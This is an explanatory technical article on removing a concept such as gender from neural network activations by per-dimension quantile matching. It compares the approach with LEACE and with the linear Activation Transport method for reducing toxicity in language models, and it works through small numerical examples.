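# Removing a concept from neural activations by matching each dimension's distribution across classes

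## What it means to remove a concept from activations

Concept erasure edits a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes for an input, so that nobody can tell from them whether the input has a chosen property, while otherwise changing them as little as possible. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes, the dialect of a tweet or the toxicity of a comment. Per-dimension matching is one of the simpler ways to attempt this. It adjusts each number separately so that its values follow the same distribution for every group of inputs. The method takes little compute and in principle equalizes each number's distribution exactly, but it does not address information in how the numbers vary together.

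### Activations, classes and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. Each entry in the list is one dimension of the activation, also called a coordinate or neuron. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. Google released this language model in 2018, and it is still a standard test case for erasure. An activation that represents a whole text is often called an embedding.

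The field's usual example is a dataset of short biographies from *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies from the web, covering twenty-eight occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, a task similar to what recruiting software does. In one invented example, the classifier has to predict that Nancy Lee is a nurse from her degree and her years in weight loss surgery and patient support. The concept here is gender, with two classes, women and men, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification. The activations of the women's biographies form one class-conditional distribution, and those of the men's biographies form another.

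Researchers test whether activations reveal the class by training a probe, a classifier whose only input is the activation. A linear probe multiplies each dimension by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and bases its prediction on the total. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of dimensions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained a nonlinear probe on BERT's activations for the biographies. It predicted gender correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for guessing without the activations.

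### Why researchers erase concepts

The oldest motive for removing a concept is fairness. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) traces the linear methods back to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 looked for the directions that encode gender bias in word embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead tried deleting words that reveal gender from the text. For each occupation, they compared the share of women whose occupation the classifier recognized with the share of men. The gap between the two shares tracked the proportion of women in the occupation, so the classifier did worst for women, relative to men, in occupations where women were already rare. Removing first names and pronouns lowered that correlation only from 0.86 to 0.71 for classifiers built on word embeddings, because other words still indicated gender.

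Erasure can also test whether a network uses a piece of information. A probe can show that an activation carries the information, but later layers may not use it. If researchers erase it, run the rest of the network on the edited activation and see performance fall, they have evidence that the network uses it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies this test to three networks trained on brain recordings, five clinical tasks and 63 signal features designed in earlier clinical and neuroscience work, 945 combinations in all. Linear probes found the feature in 847 of them. In 648 of those 847, erasing the feature reliably hurt task performance, and by more than erasing random directions did. In the other 199, the feature was present but the test did not confirm that the network used it.

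A developer may also want to change what a model does, but erasure can backfire. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. To change behavior, they prefer steering, which moves the activations of toxic text toward those of non-toxic text and leaves the non-toxic activations unchanged. The mathematics of steering and erasure is nearly the same, since both make the two class-conditional distributions more alike.

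### Two aims that pull against each other

An eraser has to make the class unpredictable while keeping the rest of the activation. The first aim is trivial to meet alone, as Singh and colleagues note, because replacing every activation with zeros makes all biographies look the same, so no probe can recover gender. But no classifier can recover the occupation or anything else either. Any constant output has this defect, so definitions of erasure always include some measure of what survives, such as the average squared distance between old and new activations or the accuracy of an occupation classifier.

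In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) define the joint aim as choosing, among all representations that are statistically independent of the concept, the one that shares the most information with the original activation. Their guarantees assume that the content worth keeping is also independent of the concept, an assumption they call idealized. It fails for the biographies, where knowing that someone is a nurse changes the odds on their gender. Removing every trace of gender would therefore also remove some information about occupation.

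Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, treat erasure as a trade-off between competing objectives. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender to 55.9%, close to a blind guess, accuracy on occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Part of that loss may come from their method, which kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions in this run.

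### The statistics, on eight invented biographies

Suppose a network has only two dimensions. Four biographies of women have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and four biographies of men have (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

The *marginal distribution* of a dimension is the distribution of its values, ignoring the other dimensions. Among both the women and the men, the first and second dimensions each take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often.

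The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) gives the share of the data at or below a given value. For the first dimension, the CDF at 3 is 0.75. The *quantile function* does the reverse, taking a share and returning the value with that share of the data at or below it, so at 0.75 it returns 3.

A *moment* is the average of a power of one dimension or of a product of several dimensions. The simplest moment is the mean, which here is 2.5 for each dimension in each class. The average of the first dimension squared is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5.

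*Covariance* measures whether two dimensions rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25 for the women and 5 − 6.25 = −1.25 for the men. The covariance of a dimension with itself is its variance, which is 1.25 for each dimension in both groups. A covariance matrix lists these numbers for every pair of dimensions.

### How much to make equal

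Under the weakest common standard, a concept counts as removed if the classes have equal means. The eight biographies already meet this standard, since both classes average (2.5, 2.5). But the two numbers still reveal gender, because if they are equal, the person is a woman.

A stricter standard requires the classes to have equal means and equal covariance matrices. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) calls this quadratic guardedness, because it prevents probes that use squares and products of pairs of dimensions from predicting the class. The eight biographies don't meet this standard, because the covariance is 1.25 in one class and −1.25 in the other. Real activations also tend not to meet it after an eraser has equalized only the means, and *MANCE* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes exploit the remaining differences in variance.

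A probe can still tell classes apart when their means and covariances are equal. Suppose that on a single dimension, one class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, while the other takes −2 in one of every eight cases, 0 in six and 2 in one. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but a probe that checks for the value 0 classifies most cases correctly. Only an identical joint distribution over all dimensions in every class rules out every probe, because the activation is then statistically independent of the class.

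### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) formalized the idea that a representation guards a concept when no classifier from a given family can predict it. Under linear guardedness, no linear probe predicts the class better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) justified equalizing the means by proving that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

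The proof in one direction takes a few lines. Let the probe's output be $b + Ax$ for an activation $x$, and let its loss $L$ be convex in that output, as squared error and the usual cross-entropy loss are. Convexity means that scattered predictions cost at least as much, on average, as their average would. If the target is 1, predicting 0 half the time and 1 half the time gives an average squared error of 0.5, while always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Within a class $z$ with mean activation $\mu_z$, therefore,

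$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + Ax,\, z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; L(b + A\mu_z,\, z).$$

If all classes share one mean $\mu$, the right-hand side becomes $L(b + A\mu, z)$, the loss of a probe that always outputs $b + A\mu$. Averaging over the classes shows that each linear probe does no better than some constant probe.

For the converse, Belrose and colleagues start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss. If the class means differ, the loss has a slope at that point with respect to the probe's weights, so a small step along the difference in means improves the prediction. The argument for equal means also extends to the stricter standard. If the classes have equal means and covariances, a linear probe can't beat the best constant guess even when it receives all the squares and pairwise products as extra inputs.

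Because the result is restricted to convex losses, a linear rule found another way may still predict the class. In the eight biographies, the two numbers add up to 5 for every man and to 2, 4, 6 or 8 for the women. The average is 5 in both classes, so a linear probe trained on a convex loss cannot tell them apart. But a rule that answers "woman" whenever the sum exceeds 5 gets six of the eight right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance, even when the class means are equal.

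Many maps equalize the class means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Read from the right, the LEACE formula first subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ and applies the whitening matrix $W$, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two dimensions covary. $P$ then picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the class label. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. With two classes, this removes one direction, leaving 767 of BERT's 768. LEACE needs class labels to fit this map, but it applies the same map to every input, so a new biography doesn't need a label.

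On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that erasure lowered accuracy on occupations only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their occupation, combined over all occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

Linear erasure barely lowers the accuracy of nonlinear probes. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, LEACE lowered the accuracy of the nonlinear gender probe from 99.4% to 98.6%. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) likewise reports over 99% after linear erasure. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they can make an erased concept linearly readable again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial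 extent after the network's first block, but within one attention sub-layer a linear probe could read it nearly as well as without erasure. Belrose and colleagues address this by fitting a new eraser at each layer in turn, on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed.

### Where per-dimension matching falls

Per-dimension matching replaces each value in a dimension with the value at the same quantile of a target distribution shared by all classes. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) uses a version called coordinatewise quantile normalization to give an image's pixels the marginal distributions of another class, such as goldfish. Matching the marginals across classes also makes the class means equal, which guarantees linear guardedness.

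Within a single dimension, the method goes further than matching means and covariances because it equalizes the whole distribution. It would therefore remove the difference between the class that takes −1 and 1 and the class that mostly takes 0. Across dimensions it guarantees less, because it doesn't force the classes to have the same covariances or the same joint distribution. In the eight invented biographies, women and men already have the same marginals, so matching each dimension to that common marginal would leave all eight points where they are. A probe that compares the two numbers would still identify every woman and every man.

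## Quantile matching in one dimension, step by step

On a single dimension, let $F_k$ be the CDF of class $k$ and $Q$ the quantile function of the target. Per-dimension matching looks up the rank of a value $x$ within its class, $F_k(x)$, and replaces $x$ with

$$T_k(x) = Q\big(F_k(x)\big).$$

Suppose that on one dimension, class A has the values {1, 2, 3, 4}, class B has the values {3, 5, 7, 9}, and the target is {2, 3.5, 5, 6.5}. Three of class B's four values are at or below 7, so 7 has rank 0.75. The target value at rank 0.75 is 5, so 7 becomes 5. Applying the same steps to every value in both classes turns each class into {2, 3.5, 5, 6.5}.

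The value 3 occurs in both classes. In class A it has rank 0.75 and becomes 5, while in class B it has rank 0.25 and becomes 2. The eraser therefore needs a true or predicted label for every input, unlike LEACE.

The recipe also works for continuous distributions. If no value repeats, a tenth of each class has a rank below 0.1, a fifth has a rank below 0.2, and so on, whatever the class's original distribution. The first step therefore gives every class the same even spread of ranks, which the target's quantile function then turns into the target distribution.

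### Why the increasing map moves values least

Many other maps would also turn class A into the target, for example one that sends 1 to 6.5 and 4 to 2. The quantile map keeps the values in order, matching the smallest value to the smallest target value and so on up to the largest. In one dimension, this is the optimal transport map, the one that moves the values the least on average.

*Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) gives a short proof for samples of equal size. Suppose a map crosses two values, so that the smaller value $a$ goes to the larger target $d$, and the larger value $b$ goes to the smaller target $c$. If the cost is a convex function $h$ of the distance and direction moved, then

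$$h(a-c) + h(b-d) \;\le\; h(a-d) + h(b-c),$$

and swapping the two targets cannot raise the cost. The reason is that both pairs of differences have the same sum, but the pair on the left lies closer together, and a convex function has a lower total on the closer pair. With the values 1 and 4 and the targets 2 and 6.5, the squared costs add up to 1 + 6.25 = 7.25 in order and 30.25 + 4 = 34.25 when crossed. Uncrossing one pair after another eventually produces the increasing map, and no step along the way makes the total worse.

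*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves the same result for general distributions, provided no single value makes up a positive share of the source data. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) states it for submodular costs, those whose mixed derivative $\partial^2 c/\partial x\,\partial y$ is negative. For the squared distance $(x-y)^2$, that derivative is −2.

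If the cost is strictly convex, the increasing map is the only optimal one, according to *Optimal transportation for a quadratic cost with convex constraints and applications* (2011). Absolute distance is convex but not strictly convex, so other maps can be equally good. For example, moving {1, 2} to {3, 4} covers a total distance of 2 + 2 in order and 3 + 1 when crossed. The increasing map is optimal in both cases, so building it doesn't require choosing between these costs.

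Applying the quantile map to each dimension also minimizes the mean squared distance between old and new activations, among all maps that give a class the target marginals. The squared distance between two activations is the sum of the squared differences in each dimension. In each dimension, the mean squared change under any such map is at least the one-dimensional minimum, and the quantile maps reach that minimum in every dimension. This holds even against maps that use all the old dimensions to compute each new one.

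### The full algorithm

Suppose there are $K$ classes and $d$ dimensions. Fitting and applying the eraser takes four steps:

1. Split the training activations by class.
2. For each class $k$ and dimension $j$, sort the values. The sorted list gives both the CDF $F_{k,j}$ and the quantile function $Q_{k,j}$.
3. For each dimension $j$, choose a target quantile function $Q_j$ that all classes share.
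4. Given a new activation $x$ from class $k$, replace every entry $x_j$ with $Q_j(F_{k,j}(x_j))$.

For BERT and two genders, step 2 sorts 1,536 lists. Sorting $n$ values takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, and the lists do not depend on one another, so a computer can sort them in parallel. The algorithm does not use gradient descent. Its one real design choice is the target in step 3.

### Choosing the target

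Three natural targets are the distribution of another class, a fixed standard normal distribution, and the barycenter of the classes. The table shows how each target changes the two example classes, with the average squared movement in the last three columns.

| Target | Both classes become | Class A | Class B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 13.5 | 6.75 |
| Standard normal | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 | 6.3 | 37.9 | 22.1 |
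| Barycenter | 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 | 3.375 | 3.375 | 3.375 |

Using *another class* as the target leaves that class untouched, and only the others move. This suits steering, which is meant to leave one class unchanged. For erasure, it changes the activations more than necessary, because shifting both classes halfway would halve the average squared distance moved.

A *standard normal* target doesn't depend on the data, so a researcher can add a third class later without refitting the first two. The ranks need one adjustment because the largest value in a sample has rank 1, where the normal quantile function is infinite. The table therefore uses the midpoints 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. This target changes the example values a lot, mainly because they are neither centered on 0 nor scaled to variance 1. A network's later layers would also receive inputs on a different scale from the one they were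 trained on.

The *barycenter* minimizes the weighted average squared movement. On the line, the squared transport cost between two distributions is the average, over all ranks $u$, of the squared gap between their quantile functions. The best target can therefore be found rank by rank. The number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the classes' values at rank $u$ is their weighted mean, so

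$$\bar Q(u) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(u),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of class $k$, usually its share of the data. An average of increasing functions is itself increasing, so $\bar Q$ is a valid quantile function. *Characterization of barycenters in the Wasserstein space by averaging optimal transport maps* (2012) proves this result in a more general form, for random distributions. In the example the weights are equal, and averaging the sorted lists gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls samples of equal size the simplest case. If the sizes differ, the lists have to be interpolated to common ranks first.

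The barycenter differs from the pooled data. If a dimension is always 0 in one class and always 10 in the other, the pooled data are half zeros and half tens, whereas the barycenter puts everything at 5. This moves the values as little as possible while making the classes match, but the network never produces a 5 in that dimension, so later layers may not work well with it.

The choice of target affects how far the activations move and how easily a simple classifier can use them, but in principle it doesn't affect how much information about the class remains. Peyré notes that increasing maps on the line compose, so mapping a class to a normal distribution and then to the barycenter gives the same result as mapping it directly to the barycenter, as long as the distributions have no repeated values. Any two continuous targets therefore differ only by an increasing map that is the same for every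 class and that a flexible enough nonlinear probe could undo.

In other fields, researchers have mostly chosen the target by habit. Le Morvan and Vert (2017), in *Supervised Quantile Normalisation*, found no rigorous principle behind the usual options, which include uniform, normal and median distributions. They proposed learning the target together with the linear model that uses the data, and this outperformed the standard targets on simulated data, images and genomic data. An eraser could similarly choose the shared target that best preserves accuracy on a given task, such as predicting occupations.

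### Fitting the map from samples

In practice, researchers have samples rather than true distributions, and the CDF and quantile function of a sample are step functions (Cuturi, Teboul and colleagues, 2020, *Supervised Quantile Normalization for Low-rank Matrix Approximation*). Suppose a new input from class B has the value 6. Two of the four training values are at or below 6, so it has the same rank as 5 and also becomes 3.5. Linear interpolation removes the steps. Since 6 is halfway between 5 and 7, it becomes 4.25, which is halfway between 3.5 and 5.

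Interpolation doesn't help with values outside the observed range, so a common solution is to clamp them. scikit-learn's *QuantileTransformer*, a standard Python implementation, sends every value beyond the fitted range to the nearest bound of the output distribution. In the example, a new value of 12 in class B would become 6.5, the same as 9. Rodríguez and colleagues, who fit straight lines rather than full quantile maps, leave such values unchanged when they suppress a concept, because they trust their estimates least in the tails. With a quantile map, leaving values unchanged can alter their order. In class A, 4 becomes 6.5, but a new value of 4.5 would stay at 4.5, below it.

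The sample quantile function is also biased, even though the sample CDF is not. On average, the share of a sample at or below 0.9 equals the true share, but the sample's quantiles tend to miss the true ones in a consistent direction. Suppose we draw four values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The largest represents the top quarter of the distribution, which averages 0.875, but the expected value of the largest draw is 0.8. The error shrinks as the sample grows and is usually worst at the extremes, where few observations fall. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, warn that this bias may make a map fitted on a modest sample generalize poorly to new inputs.

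Quantile matching also requires storing the quantiles. By default, scikit-learn keeps 1,000 quantiles per dimension, estimated from at most 10,000 samples. For BERT and two classes, one layer needs about 1.5 million numbers, not counting the targets, while a full 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000. Rodríguez and colleagues judged that storing a CDF and a quantile function for each of the millions of activations in a modern generative model could quickly become intractable, so they replaced each curve with an affine map, which has two parameters.

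The amount of data needed is modest by comparison. The error of a sample CDF shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the distribution. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the chance that the sample CDF is off by more than $\varepsilon$ anywhere is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so about 2,200 independent examples per class are enough to bring all 1,536 of BERT's class-and-dimension CDFs within 0.05 of the true CDFs at once, with 95% probability. Small errors remain in each dimension, though, and a probe that uses all 768 dimensions might add them up.

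A joint transport map has to capture how all the dimensions vary together, so estimating it takes far more data. Without further assumptions about the distribution, the transport distance between a sample of $n$ points and its population shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ when the number of dimensions $d$ is greater than two. Halving this distance takes four times as much data in one dimension, about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions and more than $10^{231}$ times as much in 768. Rodríguez and colleagues cite this curse of dimensionality as a reason for treating each dimension separately.

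### Ties

Every class is guaranteed to end up with the target distribution only if values don't repeat. Many neurons output zero repeatedly, because a common activation function, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. Any function gives all those zeros the same output, so the result can't match the target unless the target has a block of identical values at least as large. Peyré describes the obstacle as a mass that a deterministic map cannot split.

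Ignoring the problem can make the classes easier to tell apart after erasure. Suppose a neuron is zero for 60% of non-toxic comments and 30% of toxic ones, and its nonzero values, all positive, follow the same distribution in both classes. If the classes are the same size, the best probe on this neuron predicts "non-toxic" for zeros and "toxic" otherwise, with 65% accuracy. The plain quantile map with a standard normal target gives the non-toxic zeros rank 0.6 and maps them to 0.25, while it gives the toxic zeros rank 0.3 and maps them to −0.52. The zeros now have a different value in each class, so a probe can separate them. Another 30% of the toxic comments land between these two values, where there are no non-toxic comments. The best probe's accuracy rises to 80%.

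The remedy is to break ties at random. Let $F_k(x^-)$ be the share of class $k$ strictly below $x$, and draw a random number $V$ evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of $x$ is then

$$u = F_k(x^-) + V\,\big[F_k(x) - F_k(x^-)\big].$$

A zero now receives a random rank, between 0 and 0.6 if the comment is non-toxic and between 0 and 0.3 if it is toxic. Both classes then spread evenly over all the ranks, so their marginals match exactly and a probe on this neuron alone can do no better than 50% accuracy.

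This adds noise, because two comments with identical activations can now get different outputs. A barycenter target keeps the noise to a minimum. Both quantile functions are zero up to rank 0.3, so their average is zero there too. The toxic comments' zeros therefore all stay at zero, and only half of the non-toxic comments' zeros become positive.

Deterministic rules for handling ties serve other purposes. Le Morvan and Vert rank tied entries by their position in the list, which works when the whole list is available but not for a single new activation, which has no position among the training values. Another common rule gives every tied value the average of the ranks the tied values cover, but they then all map to the same output, so the match isn't exact.

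### Where the method comes from

The one-dimensional map is much older than its use on neural activations. In image processing, it is called histogram matching, and it adjusts a picture's brightness values to follow a chosen distribution. Histogram equalization, which uses a uniform target to increase contrast, was already well known by the mid-1970s, when Fittes's *Gray-level transformations for interactive image enhancement* treated it as a special case of a more general method. Le Morvan and Vert list further uses in brain scans, speech recognition and geostatistics, where the version with a normal target is called Gaussian anamorphosis.

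Biologists call quantile matching "quantile normalization". They use it on microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, because the readings vary with temperature, sample preparation and other technical conditions. In 2003, Benjamin Bolstad proposed giving every chip the same distribution of readings, and he and his co-authors tested the method that year in *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data*. According to *Making Informed Choices about Microarray Data Analysis*, it worked about as well as most of the more complex procedures of the time, and it became the default in a widely used software package. The biological version, however, ranks all the genes within one sample, while per-dimension matching for concept erasure ranks all the samples within one dimension.

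Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) brought the idea to fairness in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a selection procedure can be discriminatory even if it never uses race or sex. They reasoned that an algorithm can't have a disparate impact if nobody can predict the protected attribute from the remaining data, a condition close to the definition of concept erasure. Their repair replaces each value of a numerical attribute with the value at the same rank in a shared target distribution. For the target, they chose the *median* of the groups' quantile functions at each rank because it minimizes the total absolute movement, while the mean minimizes the squared movement. With two groups, taking the midpoint as the median gives the equally weighted barycenter.

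Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and the repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points is two standard deviations above the men's average, so he receives 625. A woman with 550 is average among women, so she receives 475. The order within each group stays the same, which Feldman and colleagues wanted so that an employer could still pick the strongest applicants. People from different groups can switch order, as these two do.

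Feldman and colleagues prove that the repaired attribute contains no information about the group, but the proof handles each attribute separately, so it doesn't cover correlations between attributes.

Because a full repair is likely to make useful predictions less accurate, they also offer two partial versions, both with a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The geometric repair moves each value a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its fully repaired value:

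$$Q_{k,\lambda}(u) = (1-\lambda)\,Q_k(u) + \lambda\,Q(u).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, class A in the running example becomes {1.5, 2.75, 4, 5.25} and class B becomes {2.5, 4.25, 6, 7.75}, so the gap between their means shrinks from 3.5 to 1.75. The combinatorial repair uses only values that some group has at that rank, and moves each value part of the way toward the median in the ordering of those values. It can change the order within a group, and it is only conjectured to make the group steadily harder to predict as $\lambda$ rises. To handle groups of different sizes, the implementation cuts every group into as many quantile buckets as the smallest group has members and represents each bucket by its median.

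Ten years later, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* used coordinatewise quantile normalization to test which statistics image classifiers rely on. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose used it inside a language model, for calibration rather than erasure. They tested whether plain-language descriptions of a model's internal features are good enough to replace the computation that produces those features. They trained a transcoder, a wide substitute for one layer's feedforward block, with 32,768 features, of which only 32 are active at a time. They then used a second language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict from each feature's description how strongly the feature would respond to a given text.

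The predictions were far too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so Paulo and Belrose mapped each feature's predicted values onto the distribution of its true values. Their method matches two sets of values for the same feature instead of two classes, and it aims to restore information rather than remove it.

Without the correction, the edited model performed as if it had barely been trained. With it, replacing all the features gave about the same loss as deleting the block's output, comparable to that of a version of the model trained on only 10–15% of the data. The normalization corrects the distribution of each feature's values, but not which texts receive the high ones. It set many false activations back to zero, but also some correct ones.

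The sampling problem for rare features also affected this study. True activations took little compute, so the authors used 10 million tokens for those, but they used only 10,000 texts for the predictions, which already required 327 million separate predictions. A feature active on one token in a thousand is truly active in only about ten of those texts, so there is little data on the part of the distribution that matters most. The authors found that the map's quality depended strongly on the size of this smaller sample, and they suspected that random error from the sample mattered more than the bias of the quantile function.

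## Linear approximations used in language and image models

Rodríguez and colleagues designed Activation Transport (AcT) to steer text and image generators. It replaces each quantile map with a straight line, which saves memory. AcT edits many layers in turn and fits each layer's maps on activations that earlier maps have already changed, so errors can build up. Using straight lines also helps limit this buildup.

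A linear map suits the data reasonably well. In the models studied, activations mostly have a single peak, with a different spread for toxic and non-toxic sentences, and a linear map can correct a difference in spread. Distributions with several peaks would need a nonlinear map, which was left for later work.

### Fitting a line to the sorted values

AcT starts from the same sorted lists as the quantile map. Let $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$ be a dimension's values in the source class, such as toxic text, and $b_{(1)} \le \dots \le b_{(n)}$ its values in the target class, with means $m_a$ and $m_b$. AcT uses the line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between $\omega a_{(i)} + \beta$ and $b_{(i)}$. This is an ordinary linear regression of one sorted list on the other, and its solution is

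$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a.$$

The ICLR version of the paper by Rodríguez and colleagues has the source's squared deviations in the denominator, as above. A preprint has the target's by misprint.

Suppose the source values are {0, 1, 2, 3} and the target values are {0, 0, 1, 7}. The means are 1.5 and 2, so the deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the source and −2, −2, −1 and 5 for the target. Their products add up to 11 and the squared source deviations add up to 5, which gives a line with slope 11 / 5 = 2.2 and intercept 2 − 2.2 × 1.5 = −1.3. The table compares this line with the exact quantile map and two other lines.

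| Map | 0, 1, 2, 3 become | Mean | Variance | Mean squared gap to the quantile map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile map | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Least-squares line (AcT) | −1.3, 0.9, 3.1, 5.3 | 2 | 6.05 | 2.45 |
| Gaussian formula | −1.91, 0.70, 3.30, 5.91 | 2 | 8.5 | 2.66 |
| Mean shift | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

The line AcT fits matches the target mean exactly but gives a variance of 6.05 instead of 8.5. It also maps 0 to −1.3, which is below every target value.

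The output variance of any least-squares line is the target variance multiplied by $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. In this example, $r^2$ is about 0.71. It equals 1 only if the two distributions differ by at most a shift and a rescaling, so in every other case AcT's outputs have too little variance.

The *Gaussian formula* uses the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, as the slope. It matches the mean and variance for any distributions, and it is the exact transport map when both are Gaussian. In the example, its slope is 2.61, and its outputs are slightly further from the quantile map's outputs than AcT's are. The *mean shift* adds $m_b - m_a$ to every value, so its slope is 1. It is the exact map only if the two distributions differ only in their means.

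Several older steering methods are also linear maps of this kind. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between the two classes' mean activations, while AURA scales down the activations of the neurons that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences, without adding an offset.

### From one line to a whole network

A language model computes a separate activation for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Storing them all for fitting would take too much memory, so AcT averages each dimension over the tokens of a sentence and fits its lines on the averages. In a test on Gemma2-2B, a small language model Google released in 2024, fitting on the last token instead of the average reduced the share of toxic continuations further, from 0.70% to 0.47%. But it also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 51.9% to 48.5%.

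Applying a line fitted on sentence averages to every token moves the sentence average as intended, because the average of a line's outputs equals its output at the average input. The distribution of single-token values can still differ between the classes. For example, a sentence with token values 0 and 4 has the same average as one with values 2 and 2, so an adjustment fitted on averages cannot account for the difference.

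When AcT suppresses a concept, it leaves values outside the fitted range unchanged, a rule called the *observed-range limit*. Without this limit, a slope of 2.2 would turn a stray value of 10 into 20.7. Rodríguez and colleagues also tried narrower ranges, starting from the middle fifth of the data, and no limit at all. The full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by less than one point. When AcT induces a concept, it moves all values, including those outside the range.

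AcT fits the layers one after another, as Belrose and colleagues do with LEACE. Fitting all layers at once on the original activations would ignore how each edit changes the input to later layers. The measured benefit of fitting in order is small. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 0.56% with the layers fitted in order and 0.65% with all layers fitted at once, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

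The *strength* $\lambda$ sets how far each value moves toward its output:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

This is the same interpolation as in Feldman and colleagues' geometric repair. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the line in the example has a slope of 1.6 and an intercept of −0.65, and the source mean moves from 1.5 to 1.75, halfway to the target. Older methods multiply a fixed vector by a strength that has no natural upper limit, so users must search for a good value for each model and task. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B toward topics such as football, AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87% of the generated sentences contained the topic. The mean shift needed a strength of about 2.5. This supports interpreting $\lambda = 1$ as a complete move from one distribution to the other.

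The linear approximations need little memory and compute. For 52 normalization layers of Gemma2-2B, the slopes and intercepts take up 0.91 megabytes. If the steering strength is fixed and the edited values are the direct output of a linear layer, a developer can fold the approximations into that layer's weights, and the steered model runs as fast as the original.

### Effects on text and images

To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text, and scored the results with a separate classifier. When applied to the type of layer where it worked best, AcT lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma2-2B (a factor of 7.5) and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama3-8B (a factor of 4.3). Both models were released in 2024.

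The side effects were modest. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rose from 13.98 to 14.79 for Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 for Llama. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 points for Llama. The models' generated text became harder for a third model, Mistral-7B, to predict, which suggests some loss of fluency.

The mean shift reduced toxicity about as much as AcT, by factors of 7.7 and 4.2, and on Gemma it worsened perplexity and MMLU less. Correcting each dimension's spread therefore brought no visible gain in this test. It helped a little on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AcT raised accuracy there from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma (25.1% with the mean shift) and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama (32.9% with the mean shift).

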